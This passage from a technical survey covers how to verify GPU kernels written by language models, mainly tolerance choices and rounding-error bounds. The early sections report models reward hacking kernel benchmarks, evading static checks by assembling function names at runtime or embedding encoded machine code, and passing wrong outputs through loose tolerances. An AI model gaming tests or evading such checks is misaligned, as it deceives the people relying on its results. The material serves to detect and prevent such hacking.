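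Static checks take little compute and always give the same result on the same code. But they detect only patterns someone has written down, and Python code can evade them by assembling a function's name while it runs. Lin and colleagues also found submissions that carried compiled machine code as encoded text, which a source checker cannot interpret.

A language model can examine what the code does and detect reward hacking that nobody anticipated. In the GPT-5 project, a second copy of GPT-5 judges every kernel that passes the reachability check, using a prompt that lists the known types of reward hacking and includes a category for unknown ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of general programming tasks, found that such judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases and that extra hidden tests added little.

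Judging whether a kernel is correct is harder. Lange and colleagues wrote prompts for three model-based verifiers for robust-kbench, the benchmark they built after Sakana's false speedups, and tuned each on 30 kernels, half of them faulty. The verifiers reached an accuracy of 0.82 for compilation errors, 0.80 for memory access and 0.73 for numerical correctness, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With only 30 kernels, the numerical-correctness figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, although the researchers report similar performance on about 20 kernels they had not used for tuning.

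An accuracy of 0.73 is too low for a final verdict. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 kernels are wrong and that the verifier correctly classifies 73% of both the wrong kernels and the correct ones. It would flag about 37 wrong kernels and 257 correct ones, so only about one in eight flagged kernels would be wrong. Lange and colleagues instead use their verifiers to choose which four of eight new kernels to test on a GPU, where compiling each one takes at least a minute. This raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% for forward passes, the calculations that produce a network's output. Most of the gain came from filtering out code that would not have compiled.

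Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 as judges to look for hacks that their other checks had missed. Each model independently read 453 kernels that had passed hidden tests with several input distributions and still beat the faster PyTorch baseline. Claude alone flagged 8 kernels, GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, and both flagged another 6. The researchers examined those 6 by hand and classified 4 as hacks. The other 2 had loop lengths fixed to the dimensions of the task, which the benchmark allows.

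Even the 4 are not all clearly wrong:

- Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel for a loss function that averages over a 32,768 × 32,768 array. It matched the labels to rows instead of columns. The task returns only the average of about a billion random terms, which hardly changes.
- Gemini 3 Flash replaced the calculated length of a vector with a constant. The constant is right unless one of the 32 groups of values that make up the vector is close to zero.
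- Claude Sonnet 4.6 started a recurrent network from zeros instead of random numbers. After 512 steps, the difference had shrunk below the tolerance.
- GPT-5.5 multiplied the numbers in a row one by one and stopped when the running product reached zero. This is correct for finite inputs, because zero times any finite number is zero. Only a later infinity or NaN would change the result.

Claude's reason for flagging the last kernel, that it would fail for inputs of 1 or more, is mistaken because the loop stops early only if the product reaches zero. A judge's explanation therefore needs checking as much as the kernel does.

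Requiring both judges to agree also excluded some incorrect kernels from the count of 4 hacks. Zhang and colleagues say the 8 kernels flagged only by Claude use incorrect algebra for transposed convolutions but happen to stay within the tolerance. Most of GPT-5.5's 34 additional flags concern edge cases, such as how a kernel handles NaN. The audit cannot show how many errors both models missed in the remaining 405 kernels.

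People still make the final decision on some results. Lin and colleagues have a person review every kernel before it becomes a new baseline, and the Stanford lab recommends inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand. People cannot inspect every entry in a large contest. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, describe a system for three public competitions on AMD chips. It combines static rules written by experts, a minimum plausible running time and a language-model judge. When the judge identifies a new hack with high confidence, the hack is added to the static rules, so catching the next copy takes almost no effort. After the system went live, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of 40,998. The comparison has no control group, so part of the drop may reflect changes in what participants submitted.

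## Why fixed tolerances pass wrong outputs and fail right ones

Even a harness that candidates cannot influence must check whether two arrays are close enough. KernelBench uses a fixed tolerance, with the same two constants for every operation and input in a given number format. But the magnitude of correct outputs varies widely between tasks, and so does the rounding error that a correct kernel may make. The same tolerance can therefore accept an array of zeros on one task and reject an accurate kernel on another.

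### When zeros pass

KernelBench's softmax task takes a matrix of 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns of random numbers between 0 and 1. For a row of d numbers, softmax computes

softmax(x_i) = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + ... + e^(x_d)).

The outputs in a row add up to 1, so they average 1/393,216, or about 2.5e-6, and the largest is about 4.0e-6. With both tolerances at 1e-2, the check accepts any error up to 0.01, about 4,000 times the average output. A kernel that returns all zeros passes because its error is never more than about 4.0e-6. It would also pass at KernelBench's fp32 default of 1e-4.

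*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) checks the first 60 tasks of Level 1 and finds four on which an all-zero output passes at the bf16 tolerance and two on which it passes at the fp32 tolerance.

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 1e-4 (fp32) | Zeros pass at 1e-2 (bf16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
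| Division by the Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum along one dimension | 0.0036 | No | Yes |
| Division by the L2 norm | 0.0068 | No | Yes |

Two softmax kernels in the researchers' own results had passed this way. One split each row into 384 chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately. Every chunk summed to 1, so every row summed to 384. The outputs were about 384 times too large, but at roughly 0.001 they were well below the tolerance. The harness measured a 1.741x speedup for this kernel, and for two days they considered it their best result.

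The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output buffer, and its rows summed to 0.0026, yet it scored a 283x speedup. Agarwal and colleagues investigated it only because such a speedup is physically impossible for an operation that spends its time moving data. The static checker found nothing wrong with either kernel because neither called a library. Both came from ordinary sampling, with no training or search that rewarded speed, so they may well have been plain mistakes.

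Du and colleagues call the range of errors that a check cannot detect its blind band. For a correct output y, the largest relative error that passes is

rtol + atol / |y|.

Softmax outputs shrink as rows get longer, so the second term grows. Du and colleagues give the largest undetectable relative error as 0.39 for rows of 64 numbers and 2,500 for rows of 393,216. An output of all zeros passes once this error reaches 1. With inputs between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 1e-2, this happens at a row length of about 160, which is short for a neural network.

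Taking the logarithm of the same outputs nearly removes the problem. In a row of 393,216 numbers, the log-softmax outputs are around −12.9, so the check allows an error of about 0.14, or about 15% in the underlying probability. The chunked kernel would fail by a wide margin. Although the two kernels have the same structure, the tolerance hid 28 of Du and colleagues' planted faults in softmax and 9 in log-softmax.

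A benchmark designer can also avoid the blind band by choosing tasks with larger outputs, but the problem is easy to overlook. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 tasks for recommender systems, and in the first draft the largest output of one task was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance. After they rescaled the initial values, every task's largest output was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

### When correct kernels fail

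The rounding error of a sum depends on the size of the numbers being added, while the relative tolerance depends on the size of the result. If large positive and negative terms cancel, the result can be tiny but the error is still large. Take the fp32 sum of 1,000,000, 0.04 and −1,000,000. Near one million, neighboring fp32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding the first two terms gives 1,000,000.0625, and subtracting a million leaves 0.0625. A kernel that cancels the two large terms first gets 0.04. Both orders are legitimate, but the results differ by 0.0225, and absolute and relative tolerances of 1e-2 together allow only 0.0104.

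Du and colleagues found that a correct fp32 kernel summing 4,096 terms exceeded KernelBench's tolerance when they scaled inputs of mixed sign by 300. When all the inputs had the same sign, the kernel stayed within tolerance even at far larger scales, because the result grew along with the error and the tolerance grew with the result.

The reference can also be the less accurate of the two. Shi gives an example from Liger-Kernel, an open-source library of kernels for training language models. The kernel computes the gradient of RMSNorm, an operation that divides each row by its root mean square. For one element, the values are:

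- 0.00146491 from a calculation in fp64, the 64-bit format;
- 0.00146484 from Liger's bf16 kernel;
- 0.0018158 from the bf16 PyTorch reference.

Liger's value is almost exactly right, and PyTorch's is 24% too high. Liger keeps its intermediate results in fp32 and rounds to bf16 at the end, whereas a reference that rounds to bf16 along the way accumulates more error. PyTorch's default tolerances allow a difference of about 0.00004 here. The two bf16 values differ by nine times that, so the test rejects the accurate kernel.

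Shi measured how common such false alarms are by running correct kernels from the Liger, Unsloth and vLLM libraries in bf16, fp16 and fp32. The inputs included normally distributed numbers, numbers with occasional large values, and arrays with a few very large columns. Separate tests used near-degenerate rows, whose values or spread are so small that normalization magnifies rounding errors. The table gives the share of correct runs that each comparison with the PyTorch reference rejected.

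| Tolerance | Liger | Unsloth | vLLM | Near-degenerate rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's defaults | 24.0% | 22.6% | 100% | 46.7% |
| 1e-2 for both constants | 0.2% | 0.1% | 42.3% | 23.9% |
| Each library's own test tolerances | 4.5% | 0% | 31.2% | 14.6% |

The 24% for Liger is 404 of 1,680 runs, including every bf16 and fp16 run of RMSNorm and of rotary embeddings. KernelBench's looser tolerance of 1e-2 removes nearly all the false rejections for Liger and Unsloth, but still rejects two in five correct runs of vLLM's kernels.

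Even for one kernel, no single tolerance suits all inputs. Shi simulated bf16 RMSNorm gradient kernels that add numbers in different orders, and looked for the smallest tolerance that would accept every correct run. It was 0.00625 for normally distributed inputs, but 20 times as much, 0.125, for near-degenerate rows. In these rows, the mean square is about as small as the constant RMSNorm adds to it to avoid dividing by zero, and the division greatly amplifies earlier errors. Setting the tolerance to 0.125 to accommodate these rows also means accepting errors of more than 12% on ordinary inputs.

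Using an fp64 reference removes the reference's error, but the kernel's error still depends on the input. Shi tuned tolerances as a developer might before a release, choosing for each Liger kernel the smallest value that passed on ten sets of normally distributed inputs in one shape. On a wider range of inputs and shapes, these tolerances rejected 20% of correct runs when the reference was PyTorch and 18% when it was fp64.

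Shi then tried 400 ways of tuning the tolerances, setting them separately for each kernel or each output and using various safety margins. Among those that rejected at most 1% of correct Liger runs in every group of inputs, the best caught 31 of 53 planted faults. To catch 50, a tuned tolerance had to reject at least 12% of correct runs on the main inputs and 35% on near-degenerate rows. Shi's own method, which calculates a separate bound for every output element, caught 50 without rejecting any correct runs.

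False alarms can also change which model appears to write the best kernels. Zhang and colleagues scored seven models at tolerances of 1e-3 and 1e-4. On Level 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks sixth for correctness at 1e-3, with 83%. At 1e-4 its score is still 83%, but it ties for first because GPT-5.5 drops to 83% and the other models score lower. GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch rises from 0.90x to 1.25x, although its kernels are no faster. The stricter tolerance mostly removes from the average kernels that sum many numbers, and these tend to be slower than PyTorch.

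Zhang and colleagues prefer 1e-3 based on an estimate that legitimate rounding error can reach about 6e-4. The estimate is for typical tasks, and some of the rejected kernels may be less accurate than they should be. Gemini's score did not fall at all under the stricter limit, which suggests that kernels for many of these tasks can meet it.

### How tolerances loosen

When a correct kernel fails its test, the developer's work stops immediately, and the quickest remedy is to raise the tolerance. A bug that the test misses may go unnoticed for months. Shi searched the full histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries and found 125 commits that appeared to loosen a test tolerance and 70 that appeared to tighten one. In a checked sample of 40 from each group, 35 of the loosenings and 25 of the tightenings were genuine. After correcting for the misclassified commits, Shi estimates that developers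 loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

Many of these changes may have been justified, since a tolerance that rejects correct kernels is too tight for its inputs. But the new value applies to every input in the test, including those for which the old value worked. In the current versions of the libraries, 45% of the relative tolerances for bf16 are at least as loose as PyTorch's default of 1.6e-2. One Liger test for bf16 has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. AMD's kernel library, aiter, had tests with an absolute tolerance of 100, and its developers have proposed replacing this with a value calculated from the number formats and the number of terms in the sum.

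vLLM, a program for running language models, had a serious bug that such a test missed. The bug was in its kernels for Mamba2, an architecture that processes a sequence in fixed-size chunks. vLLM handles several users' sequences together, so one sequence can begin in the middle of a chunk. If that sequence continued from a saved state and the chunk was longer than one tile, the kernel used a wrong memory offset and corrupted the output. For most chunk sizes, the test set both tolerances to 0.5. At that setting, a correct value of 1 allows anything from 0 to 2.

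The loose tolerance was probably not the only reason the bug survived, and the test's choice of inputs and outputs may have hidden it more. The test compared only one channel of one of the model's output heads, and it left out bf16 for this kind of batching. When Shi ran the faulty kernel on inputs chosen to trigger the bug and compared its full output, the error exceeded the old test's tolerance in 75 of 80 runs.

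vLLM's developers fixed the offset in August 2025 and tightened the tolerance to between 5e-3 and 1e-2. A second bug in the same code remained for about four more weeks. It affected sequences that began in one chunk and continued into the next. Shi later compared the faulty and corrected kernels on such sequences with both tolerances at 1e-2. In 51 of 90 runs, the test rejected the faulty kernel and accepted the corrected one. In 35 runs, it rejected the corrected kernel.

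### References that cannot judge a kernel

Some tasks have a reference that no tolerance can rescue. Zhang and colleagues found three in KernelBench's Level 2 whose correct output is always zero:

- Task 23 normalizes groups of numbers so that each group has a mean of zero, then takes the mean of the result.
- Task 80 reduces each row to its largest value, then subtracts the row's mean. The row now has only one number, so its mean is that number and the difference is zero. The last step, GELU, also turns zero into zero.
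- Task 83 replaces every positive number with zero, then replaces every negative number with zero.

GPT-5.5 recognized all three tasks and returned zeros, for speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. These kernels are mathematically correct, so better test inputs cannot catch them. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the tasks from their benchmark. To look for similar tasks, they ran all 250 references with three random seeds on the original inputs and on inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Only these three gave the same output for every seed under all four conditions. Tests on the original inputs alone would have flagged many more tasks, mostly deep untrained networks whose outputs are lost in rounding noise.

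Du and colleagues ran KernelBench reference implementations in fp32 and again in fp64, then compared the results using KernelBench's tolerance. In two Level 3 tasks, the reference failed this test. One of these tasks, based on Mamba2, applies the exponential function to running totals of random parameters, so its outputs reach 10^20. Its fp32 and fp64 results differed by more than the tolerance at 352 positions.

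The other task is a network in which softmax feeds into batch normalization. Softmax produces small values that are close together, and batch normalization divides by their spread, which magnifies any rounding error. Here Du and colleagues found 9,379 violations and differences of up to 0.74. The fp32 reference was closer to a candidate that the test had rejected than to the fp64 result.

A pass or failure on either task therefore does not show whether the kernel is correct. Zhang and colleagues had screened their references for non-finite values, but these two references return finite numbers, so they stayed in the benchmark. Running every reference in both formats before release would have exposed them.

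A test with a sound reference can also fail correct kernels if it is set up wrongly. Many KernelBench tasks fill a layer's weights with random numbers. Agarwal and colleagues at first did not reset the random seed before creating the candidate, so its weights differed from the reference's, and three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of 140%.

### Scaling the error to the output

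Dropping the absolute tolerance and using only relative error would stop an all-zero softmax from passing, but dividing by correct outputs at or near zero turns harmless rounding into a huge relative error. Agarwal and colleagues tried to prevent this by never dividing by less than 10^-12. That limit was far too small, so three correct convolution kernels appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10^11.

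Their final check compares the error with the size of the whole output. If y is the reference's output and ŷ is the candidate's, a kernel has to satisfy both

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02 and max|ŷ − y| / max|y| < 0.05.

The first measure is the relative Frobenius error, where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared elements. The second divides the largest error by the largest output. Multiplying both arrays by the same number changes neither measure, so small outputs get no extra allowance. An all-zero output has an error of exactly 1 on both. The chunked softmax kernel has a Frobenius error of about 383, and the kernel that wrote 0.3% of its buffer has an error of nearly 1.

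Agarwal and colleagues also check how much of the output the kernel wrote and, where possible, a property such as softmax rows summing to 1. They say any one of their checks would have caught both kernels. This seems wrong for the check on how much was written, since the chunked kernel must have filled its whole output for the rows to sum to 384.

Each error measure catches some errors that the other misses. In the softmax task, a kernel could leave one of the 4,096 rows at zero and have a Frobenius error of only about 0.016, because the other rows dominate the total. But its largest error would equal a typical large output, so the kernel would fail the second measure.

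Both measures can miss errors when some parts of the output are much larger than others. Suppose half the elements should be 100 and the other half should be 1. A kernel that returns 2 for every element that should be 1 has an error of about 0.01 on both measures and passes, even though half its output is twice what it should be. Calculating errors separately for each row would catch this if the large and small values were in different rows.

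Averages can also hide errors. A kernel from Kimi K2.6 matched a loss function's labels to the wrong axis, but with the benchmark's random inputs, the mistake changes the loss by only about 0.00001. Using relative error doesn't help because the correct loss is close to 1, and a tolerance tight enough to catch the mistake would be close to the rounding error of a correct kernel.

The scaled measures also fail on tasks whose true output is zero. In task 23, rounding usually leaves tiny nonzero values in the reference output, and a correct kernel that adds in a different order produces different ones. The relative error between the two can be 1 or more, so the check would reject a correct kernel. A minimum denominator would prevent this, but it works like an absolute tolerance, and someone again has to choose it for each task.

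## Calculating how much rounding error is legitimate

A tester can calculate a tolerance instead of guessing it. The rounding error of a correct kernel depends on how often it rounds, how coarse each rounding is and how large the numbers are, so a tester can use these to work out an upper bound. This takes a few lines of algebra for a single sum, but a whole kernel mixes number formats and functions, so the tester needs a program to calculate the bound.

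### The worst case for an inner product

Every element of a matrix product is an inner product, s = x_1y_1 + ... + x_ny_n. The standard model of floating-point arithmetic treats each operation as exact except for a small relative error. A computed a + b equals (a + b)(1 + δ), where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. If a kernel adds the products from left to right, the first product goes through one rounding when the kernel computes it and another at each of the n − 1 additions. No term goes through more than n roundings, whatever the order of the additions. The computed sum is therefore

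ŝ = x_1y_1(1 + ψ_1) + ... + x_ny_n(1 + ψ_n),

where each 1 + ψ_i is a product of at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. If every factor errs by the full u in the same direction, ψ_i is about nu. The exact bound, which holds when nu is less than 1, is

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ_n (|x_1y_1| + ... + |x_ny_n|), with γ_n = nu / (1 − nu).

The bracket contains absolute values, so unlike a relative tolerance, the bound stays large when the terms cancel.

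With n = 4,096 and an fp32 accumulator, nu is 2^-12, or about 2.4e-4. If the inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the absolute products add up to about 2,600 and a typical result has a magnitude of 64. The bound is then about 0.64, or 1% of a typical result. KernelBench's tolerance of 1e-2 happens to allow almost the same error, 0.65, for a result of 64. For a result near zero, it allows only about 0.01, while the bound is still 0.64.

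A kernel that adds in a balanced tree has a much smaller worst-case rounding error, because each term goes through 12 additions instead of up to 4,095 in a plain loop. But a checker that accepts any order of addition has to allow for the plain loop's larger error.

### Errors that partly cancel

The worst case requires every rounding to err as far as possible in the same direction. In practice some go up and others down. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, derive a bound that takes this into account. They treat the rounding errors as independent random variables with a mean of zero and assume nothing else about their distribution. A concentration inequality, which limits the chance that a sum of bounded random terms strays far from its mean, then lets them replace γ_n with

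γ̃_n = exp(λ√n u + nu² / (1 − u)) − 1,

which is about λ√n u when that number is small. The chance that the bound fails is at most 2n exp(−λ²(1 − u)² / 2), so a tester chooses λ according to the risk of a false alarm. For n = 4,096 and a risk of one in a million, λ has to be about 6.8. In fp32, √n u is 3.8e-6, which gives a factor of 2.6e-5. That is about a tenth of the worst case, and the bound in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.067.

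With 16-bit accumulators the same calculation gives very different answers:

| Accumulator | nu | Worst-case factor | √n u | Probabilistic factor at a risk of 1e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 | 0.0000038 | 0.000026 |
| fp16 | 2 | Does not apply | 0.031 | 0.24 |
| bf16 | 16 | Does not apply | 0.25 | 4.8 |

For both 16-bit formats nu exceeds 1, so the worst-case formula gives no bound. The probabilistic bound for fp16 is 24% of the sum of absolute products, which is loose but still useful. For bf16 it is 4.8 times that sum, which is useless because even a kernel that always returned zero would pass, since its error can't exceed the sum.

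In experiments, the errors were smaller than the theorem guarantees. Higham and Mary tested the bound with λ = 1 on 5,000 fp32 inner products of random vectors with entries between 0 and 1, and it held for all but one. In fp16, with a thousand terms or more, the worst-case bound could not guarantee a single correct digit, but the actual error was around 1%.

*Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, a second paper by Higham and Mary, makes the weaker assumption that each rounding error has a mean of zero given all the earlier ones. For left-to-right summation, it also removes the factor n from the probability that the bound fails, so a λ of 5.4 is enough to keep that probability to one in a million. It also explains why inputs that average zero lead to much smaller errors. The rounding error of each addition is proportional to the running total, which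 stays small when positive and negative terms offset each other. The error relative to the sum of absolute values then hardly grows with n. So even the √n bound is loose for normally distributed test inputs, and a faulty kernel can stay within it while being far less accurate than a typical correct one.

### Tolerances from formats and from past runs

Some developers already use simple versions of the worst-case bound. AMD's *include/ck_tile/host/check_err.hpp Source File* contains a function that calculates a relative tolerance from the number formats alone. It returns the largest of three errors: one rounding in the format of the calculation, one in the format of the output, and one accumulator rounding for each of K additions. The proposal for AMD's aiter library follows the same idea. As Shi gives it, the tolerances are

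rtol = f × max(u_c, u_o, K u_acc) and atol = f × M × max(u_c, 2u_o, K u_acc),

where u_c, u_o and u_acc are the unit roundoffs for calculation, output and accumulator, f is a safety factor, and M is the largest power of two that does not exceed the largest output.

For a bf16 matrix product with an fp32 accumulator and K = 4,096, the output format determines the tolerance, since its unit roundoff of 0.0039 is well above K u_acc, which is 0.00024. If the largest output is 200, then M is 128 and, with f = 1, the absolute tolerance is exactly 1. A kernel could therefore return zero for an element whose correct value is 1 and still pass. Like a fixed tolerance, the formula can miss large relative errors in small elements, although its tolerance scales with the largest output.

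Calibration instead measures the error of correct runs. For the bf16 and fp32 problems in SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the absolute tolerance it needs and multiply that by 1.25. Each workload has its own absolute tolerance, relative tolerance and minimum share of matching elements. If the share is below 100%, a kernel can get a few elements completely wrong and still pass. The reference is only one of many correct implementations, so the 25% margin has to cover kernels that add in a different order.

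In *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) derives tolerances from correct kernels by measuring their error against an fp64 reference. For each operation and number format, Sarkar records the largest error in each passing run and sets the tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. The resulting absolute tolerances were far tighter than the hand-picked ones. The tolerance for fp16 attention fell from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184, and the one for fp32 layer normalization fell by a factor of 7.

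Sarkar then applied the new tolerances to seven faulty kernels that imitate the mistakes of language models. Detection rose from 73.2% to 82.4% of 2,467 runs. The new tolerances also produced 20 false alarms in 1,882 runs of correct kernels, where the old tolerances had produced none. Detection improved most for softmax kernels that mishandle the end of a row. For one of these in fp16, it rose from 28% to 66%. Detection of a faulty GELU kernel in fp16 was already 96% and did not change.

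The false-alarm rate of about 1% would probably be higher on new runs, because Sarkar calibrated and tested on the same runs. Shi tried the procedure on the Liger, Unsloth and vLLM kernels. Tolerances calibrated on the test runs themselves rejected 2.2% to 4.6% of correct runs, while those calibrated beforehand, on normally distributed inputs in one shape, rejected 31% to 41%. Sarkar's data cover more shapes and kinds of input than Shi's calibration runs did, so tolerances calibrated on that data might work better on new runs. Still, one correct run in twenty exceeds the 95th percentile by definition, and only the factor of 1.5 can keep such runs from being rejected.

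Calibration also needs previous correct runs, which a new operation doesn't have. Shah and Shrestha (2026) make this objection to Sarkar's method in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. For sums of N terms, they use an absolute tolerance of about 4ε√N times the scale of the data, where ε is the precision of the format. For 4,096 terms in fp32, 4ε√N is 1.5e-5 if ε is the unit roundoff and 3.1e-5 if ε is twice that, as in PyTorch. The factor from Higham and Mary's first theorem, 2.6e-5, lies between the two.

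### A separate bound for every output element

RMSNorm squares the elements of a row, sums them, takes a reciprocal square root and multiplies twice, rounding to bf16 partway through, so an error formula for a single sum does not cover it. Shi's tool, numoracle, tracks rounding errors through the whole calculation to compute a separate bound for each output element.

The tester starts by writing the reference as a short program and stating the format to which a correct kernel rounds the result of each operation. Shi calls these statements the precision plan. In the plan for Liger's RMSNorm, the kernel reads a bf16 row, squares its elements and sums them in fp32. Still in fp32, it divides the sum by the row length, adds the small constant and takes the reciprocal square root. It multiplies the row by the result and rounds to bf16, then multiplies by the weights and rounds to bf16 again. The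 plan leaves open the order and tiling of the sum, and whether the GPU merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation with a single rounding.

numoracle runs this program in fp64 on the same inputs as the kernel. Each fp64 result is a shadow value, v, and next to it the tool keeps an account of the error that a correct kernel could have at that point. Every rounding in the plan adds a new error of at most u times the size of the value, with a small allowance for the errors already in it. Later operations rescale the existing errors. Multiplying by 3 triples them, and applying a function multiplies them by the function's slope. An error of 0.000001 in an input of 10, for example, becomes an error of 0.022 in its exponential. GPUs only approximate functions such as the exponential, so each call adds a further allowance.

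numoracle records which positions share a rounding error. It adds the shared copies in full and combines unrelated errors as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a kernel rounds the number 1 + 3 × 2^-9 to bf16, multiplies 4,096 ones by the rounded number and sums the products. The rounding makes the number too large by 2^-9, and the sum contains that error 4,096 times, so the sum is off by exactly 8. If the 4,096 errors were treated as independent, most of them would be expected to cancel, and the resulting bound of 1.42 would reject the correct kernel every time. numoracle's bound is 17.1.

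The bound for an output element is

B = D + min(W, λR), with λ = √(2 ln(8N / δ)).

D covers the errors that may not cancel, such as those of approximate functions. W is the worst-case total of the remaining rounding errors, and R is their combined size if unrelated errors partly cancel. N is the number of output elements in the call, and δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm anywhere in that call, which Shi sets to one in a million. λ is 5.6 for a single output and 7.7 for a million, so the bound is only slightly looser for large outputs. The kernel fails if any output differs from its shadow value by more than B.

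The rounding-interval check can catch errors in the last rounding that the first check misses. It takes the lowest and highest values that a correct kernel could have had before the bf16 store, rounds both to bf16, and accepts only outputs between the two results, inclusive. Suppose the exact value before the store is 1.905 and the earlier errors are negligible. The neighboring bf16 numbers are 1.8984 and 1.9063, and a correct kernel stores the nearer one, 1.9063. A faulty kernel that drops the extra digits stores 1.8984. Its error, 0.0066, is less than u × 1.905, or 0.0074, so the first check accepts it. The rounding-interval check rejects it because the lowest and highest values both round to 1.9063.

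### False alarms, planted faults and old bugs

Shi tested numoracle on 13 operators written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. Six came from Liger, five from Unsloth and two from vLLM. Each operator ran in bf16, fp16 and fp32 and in four shapes, on an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell and on an older A100. On each GPU, numoracle rejected none of the 3,960 runs of the original kernels and none of the 30,000 runs of variants with harmless changes, such as a different block size or order of addition.

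It was also more sensitive than the fixed tolerances and AMD's formula. The table shows how many mutants (kernels with one planted fault) each method caught on the newer GPU. A mutant counts as caught only if the method rejects it and accepts the correct kernel on the same input.

| Method | Liger (53) | Unsloth (27) | vLLM (44) | All (124) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 50 | 25 | 41 | 116 |
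| AMD's aiter formula, f = 1 | 30 | 21 | 32 | 83 |
| 1e-2 for both constants | 26 | 19 | 31 | 76 |
| PyTorch's defaults | 40 | 19 | 0 | 59 |

PyTorch's default tolerances score zero on vLLM because they also reject every correct run there. The libraries' own test tolerances do not cover every format. On the inputs they do cover, they caught 77 mutants, compared with 106 for numoracle.

numoracle's advantage depends on the number format. It rejected 85% of the faulty Liger runs in bf16 and 83% in fp16, while no fixed method exceeded 73% in either. In fp32 it rejected only 43%, about the same as PyTorch's defaults and the aiter formula. Rounding errors in fp32 are so small that the allowance for approximate functions makes up most of the bound. The method is therefore weaker for fp32 tasks, which are common in kernel benchmarks.

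A fixed tolerance can match numoracle if someone chooses it with full knowledge of the inputs and the mutants. Shi searched for the best tolerance for each Liger kernel and format this way, and these tolerances caught 52 of the 53 mutants. On near-degenerate rows, the same tolerances rejected 70% of correct runs, while numoracle rejected none and caught all 22 mutants that had any effect.

Planted faults may not resemble real ones, so Shi also ran old versions of kernels that were later fixed. The figures below count the runs in which a method rejected the faulty version and accepted the repaired one.

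| Bug | numoracle | The project's test tolerance before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Liger cross-entropy: gradient calculated after an early low-precision store | 49 of 80 | 20 of 40 |
| Liger fused loss: projection kept in the input format | 128 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| Liger LayerNorm: row statistics saved in the input format | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Liger RMSNorm: conversions to fp32 in the wrong places | 149 of 160 | 0 of 80 |
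| Liger GEGLU: missing conversion to bf16 | 0 of 80 | Not tested |
| Unsloth cross-entropy: padding mask not restored | 120 of 120 | Not tested |
| Unsloth RMSNorm: gradients stored with gaps in memory | 440 of 560 | Not tested |
| vLLM Mamba2: wrong memory offset | 120 of 120 | 75 of 80 |
| vLLM Mamba2: sequence continuing into the next chunk | 83 of 90 | Not tested |

numoracle accepted every run of the fully repaired versions. The GEGLU kernel that it never rejected was not inaccurate. It skipped a rounding that the widely used Hugging Face version performs, which made it more accurate than the version it was supposed to match. For the fused loss, the result depends on the hardware, and on the A100 the tool caught the bug in 86 of 200 runs instead of 128.

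Shi next tried inputs that nothing had been tuned for, including values spread over six orders of magnitude and rows with a large common offset. Again, numoracle raised no false alarms, while the tuned tolerances rejected 29% to 30% of correct runs on those two kinds of input. Of 216 runs of faulty kernels with shifted inputs, numoracle caught 179 and a tolerance of 1e-2 caught 49.

Besides pass and fail, the final version of numoracle can report a result as inconclusive. It does this when a value's error range extends beyond the largest number its format can hold, or when a divisor's error range reaches zero. This happened in 634 of the 17,016 calls with shifted inputs. All 634 were calls to fp16 activation functions with outputs close to the format's maximum. The kernels were correct, but the bound was too loose to confirm it. A harness that uses such a tool for rewards therefore needs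 a rule for inconclusive results.

The check takes 5 to 14 milliseconds for a Liger kernel on the newer GPU. This is a median of 83 times as long as running the kernel, but negligible compared with the time it takes to compile it.

### When the assumptions fail

The one-in-a-million risk is a probability in the mathematical model, not the share of real runs that would fail. On a real GPU, a fixed input produces the same rounding errors in every run if the order of operations stays the same. The model is plausible when the low digits of the inputs are random. Higham and Mary show two cases in which it does not hold.

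In the first case, all the terms of the sum are identical. While the running total is between one power of two and the next, every addition makes the same error. The accumulated error therefore grows faster than √n, and the bound fails even with a larger λ. The second case is a very long sum of nonnegative numbers. In fp32, after about a million terms, the running total is so large that more and more additions lose part or all of the new term, and the errors no longer average zero. In fp16, this starts at around 10,000 terms.

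Stochastic rounding does satisfy the assumption. It chooses between the two neighboring numbers at random, favoring the nearer one. Connolly, Higham and Mary (2020), in *Stochastic Rounding and its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, prove that its errors have a mean of zero whatever the earlier errors were. Ordinary kernels round to the nearest number instead.

For inputs that violate the model's assumptions, numoracle has a mode that uses the worst-case total W throughout. On the 13 operators, this mode still caught 116 mutants, and the share of faulty runs it rejected fell by only 3.7 percentage points for Liger and 4.6 for Unsloth. The drop was small because most of the bound for these kernels comes from the final rounding to 16 bits, which cancellation between errors cannot reduce. The probabilistic part matters more in long calculations. In simulations of matrix products with 4-bit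 and 8-bit inputs, the worst-case bounds were 2.2 to 2.8 times as wide as the probabilistic ones, and for cross-entropy they were 4.4 times as wide. None of the 13 operators is a plain matrix multiplication, so most of the evidence for the tool on that operation comes from simulated kernels.

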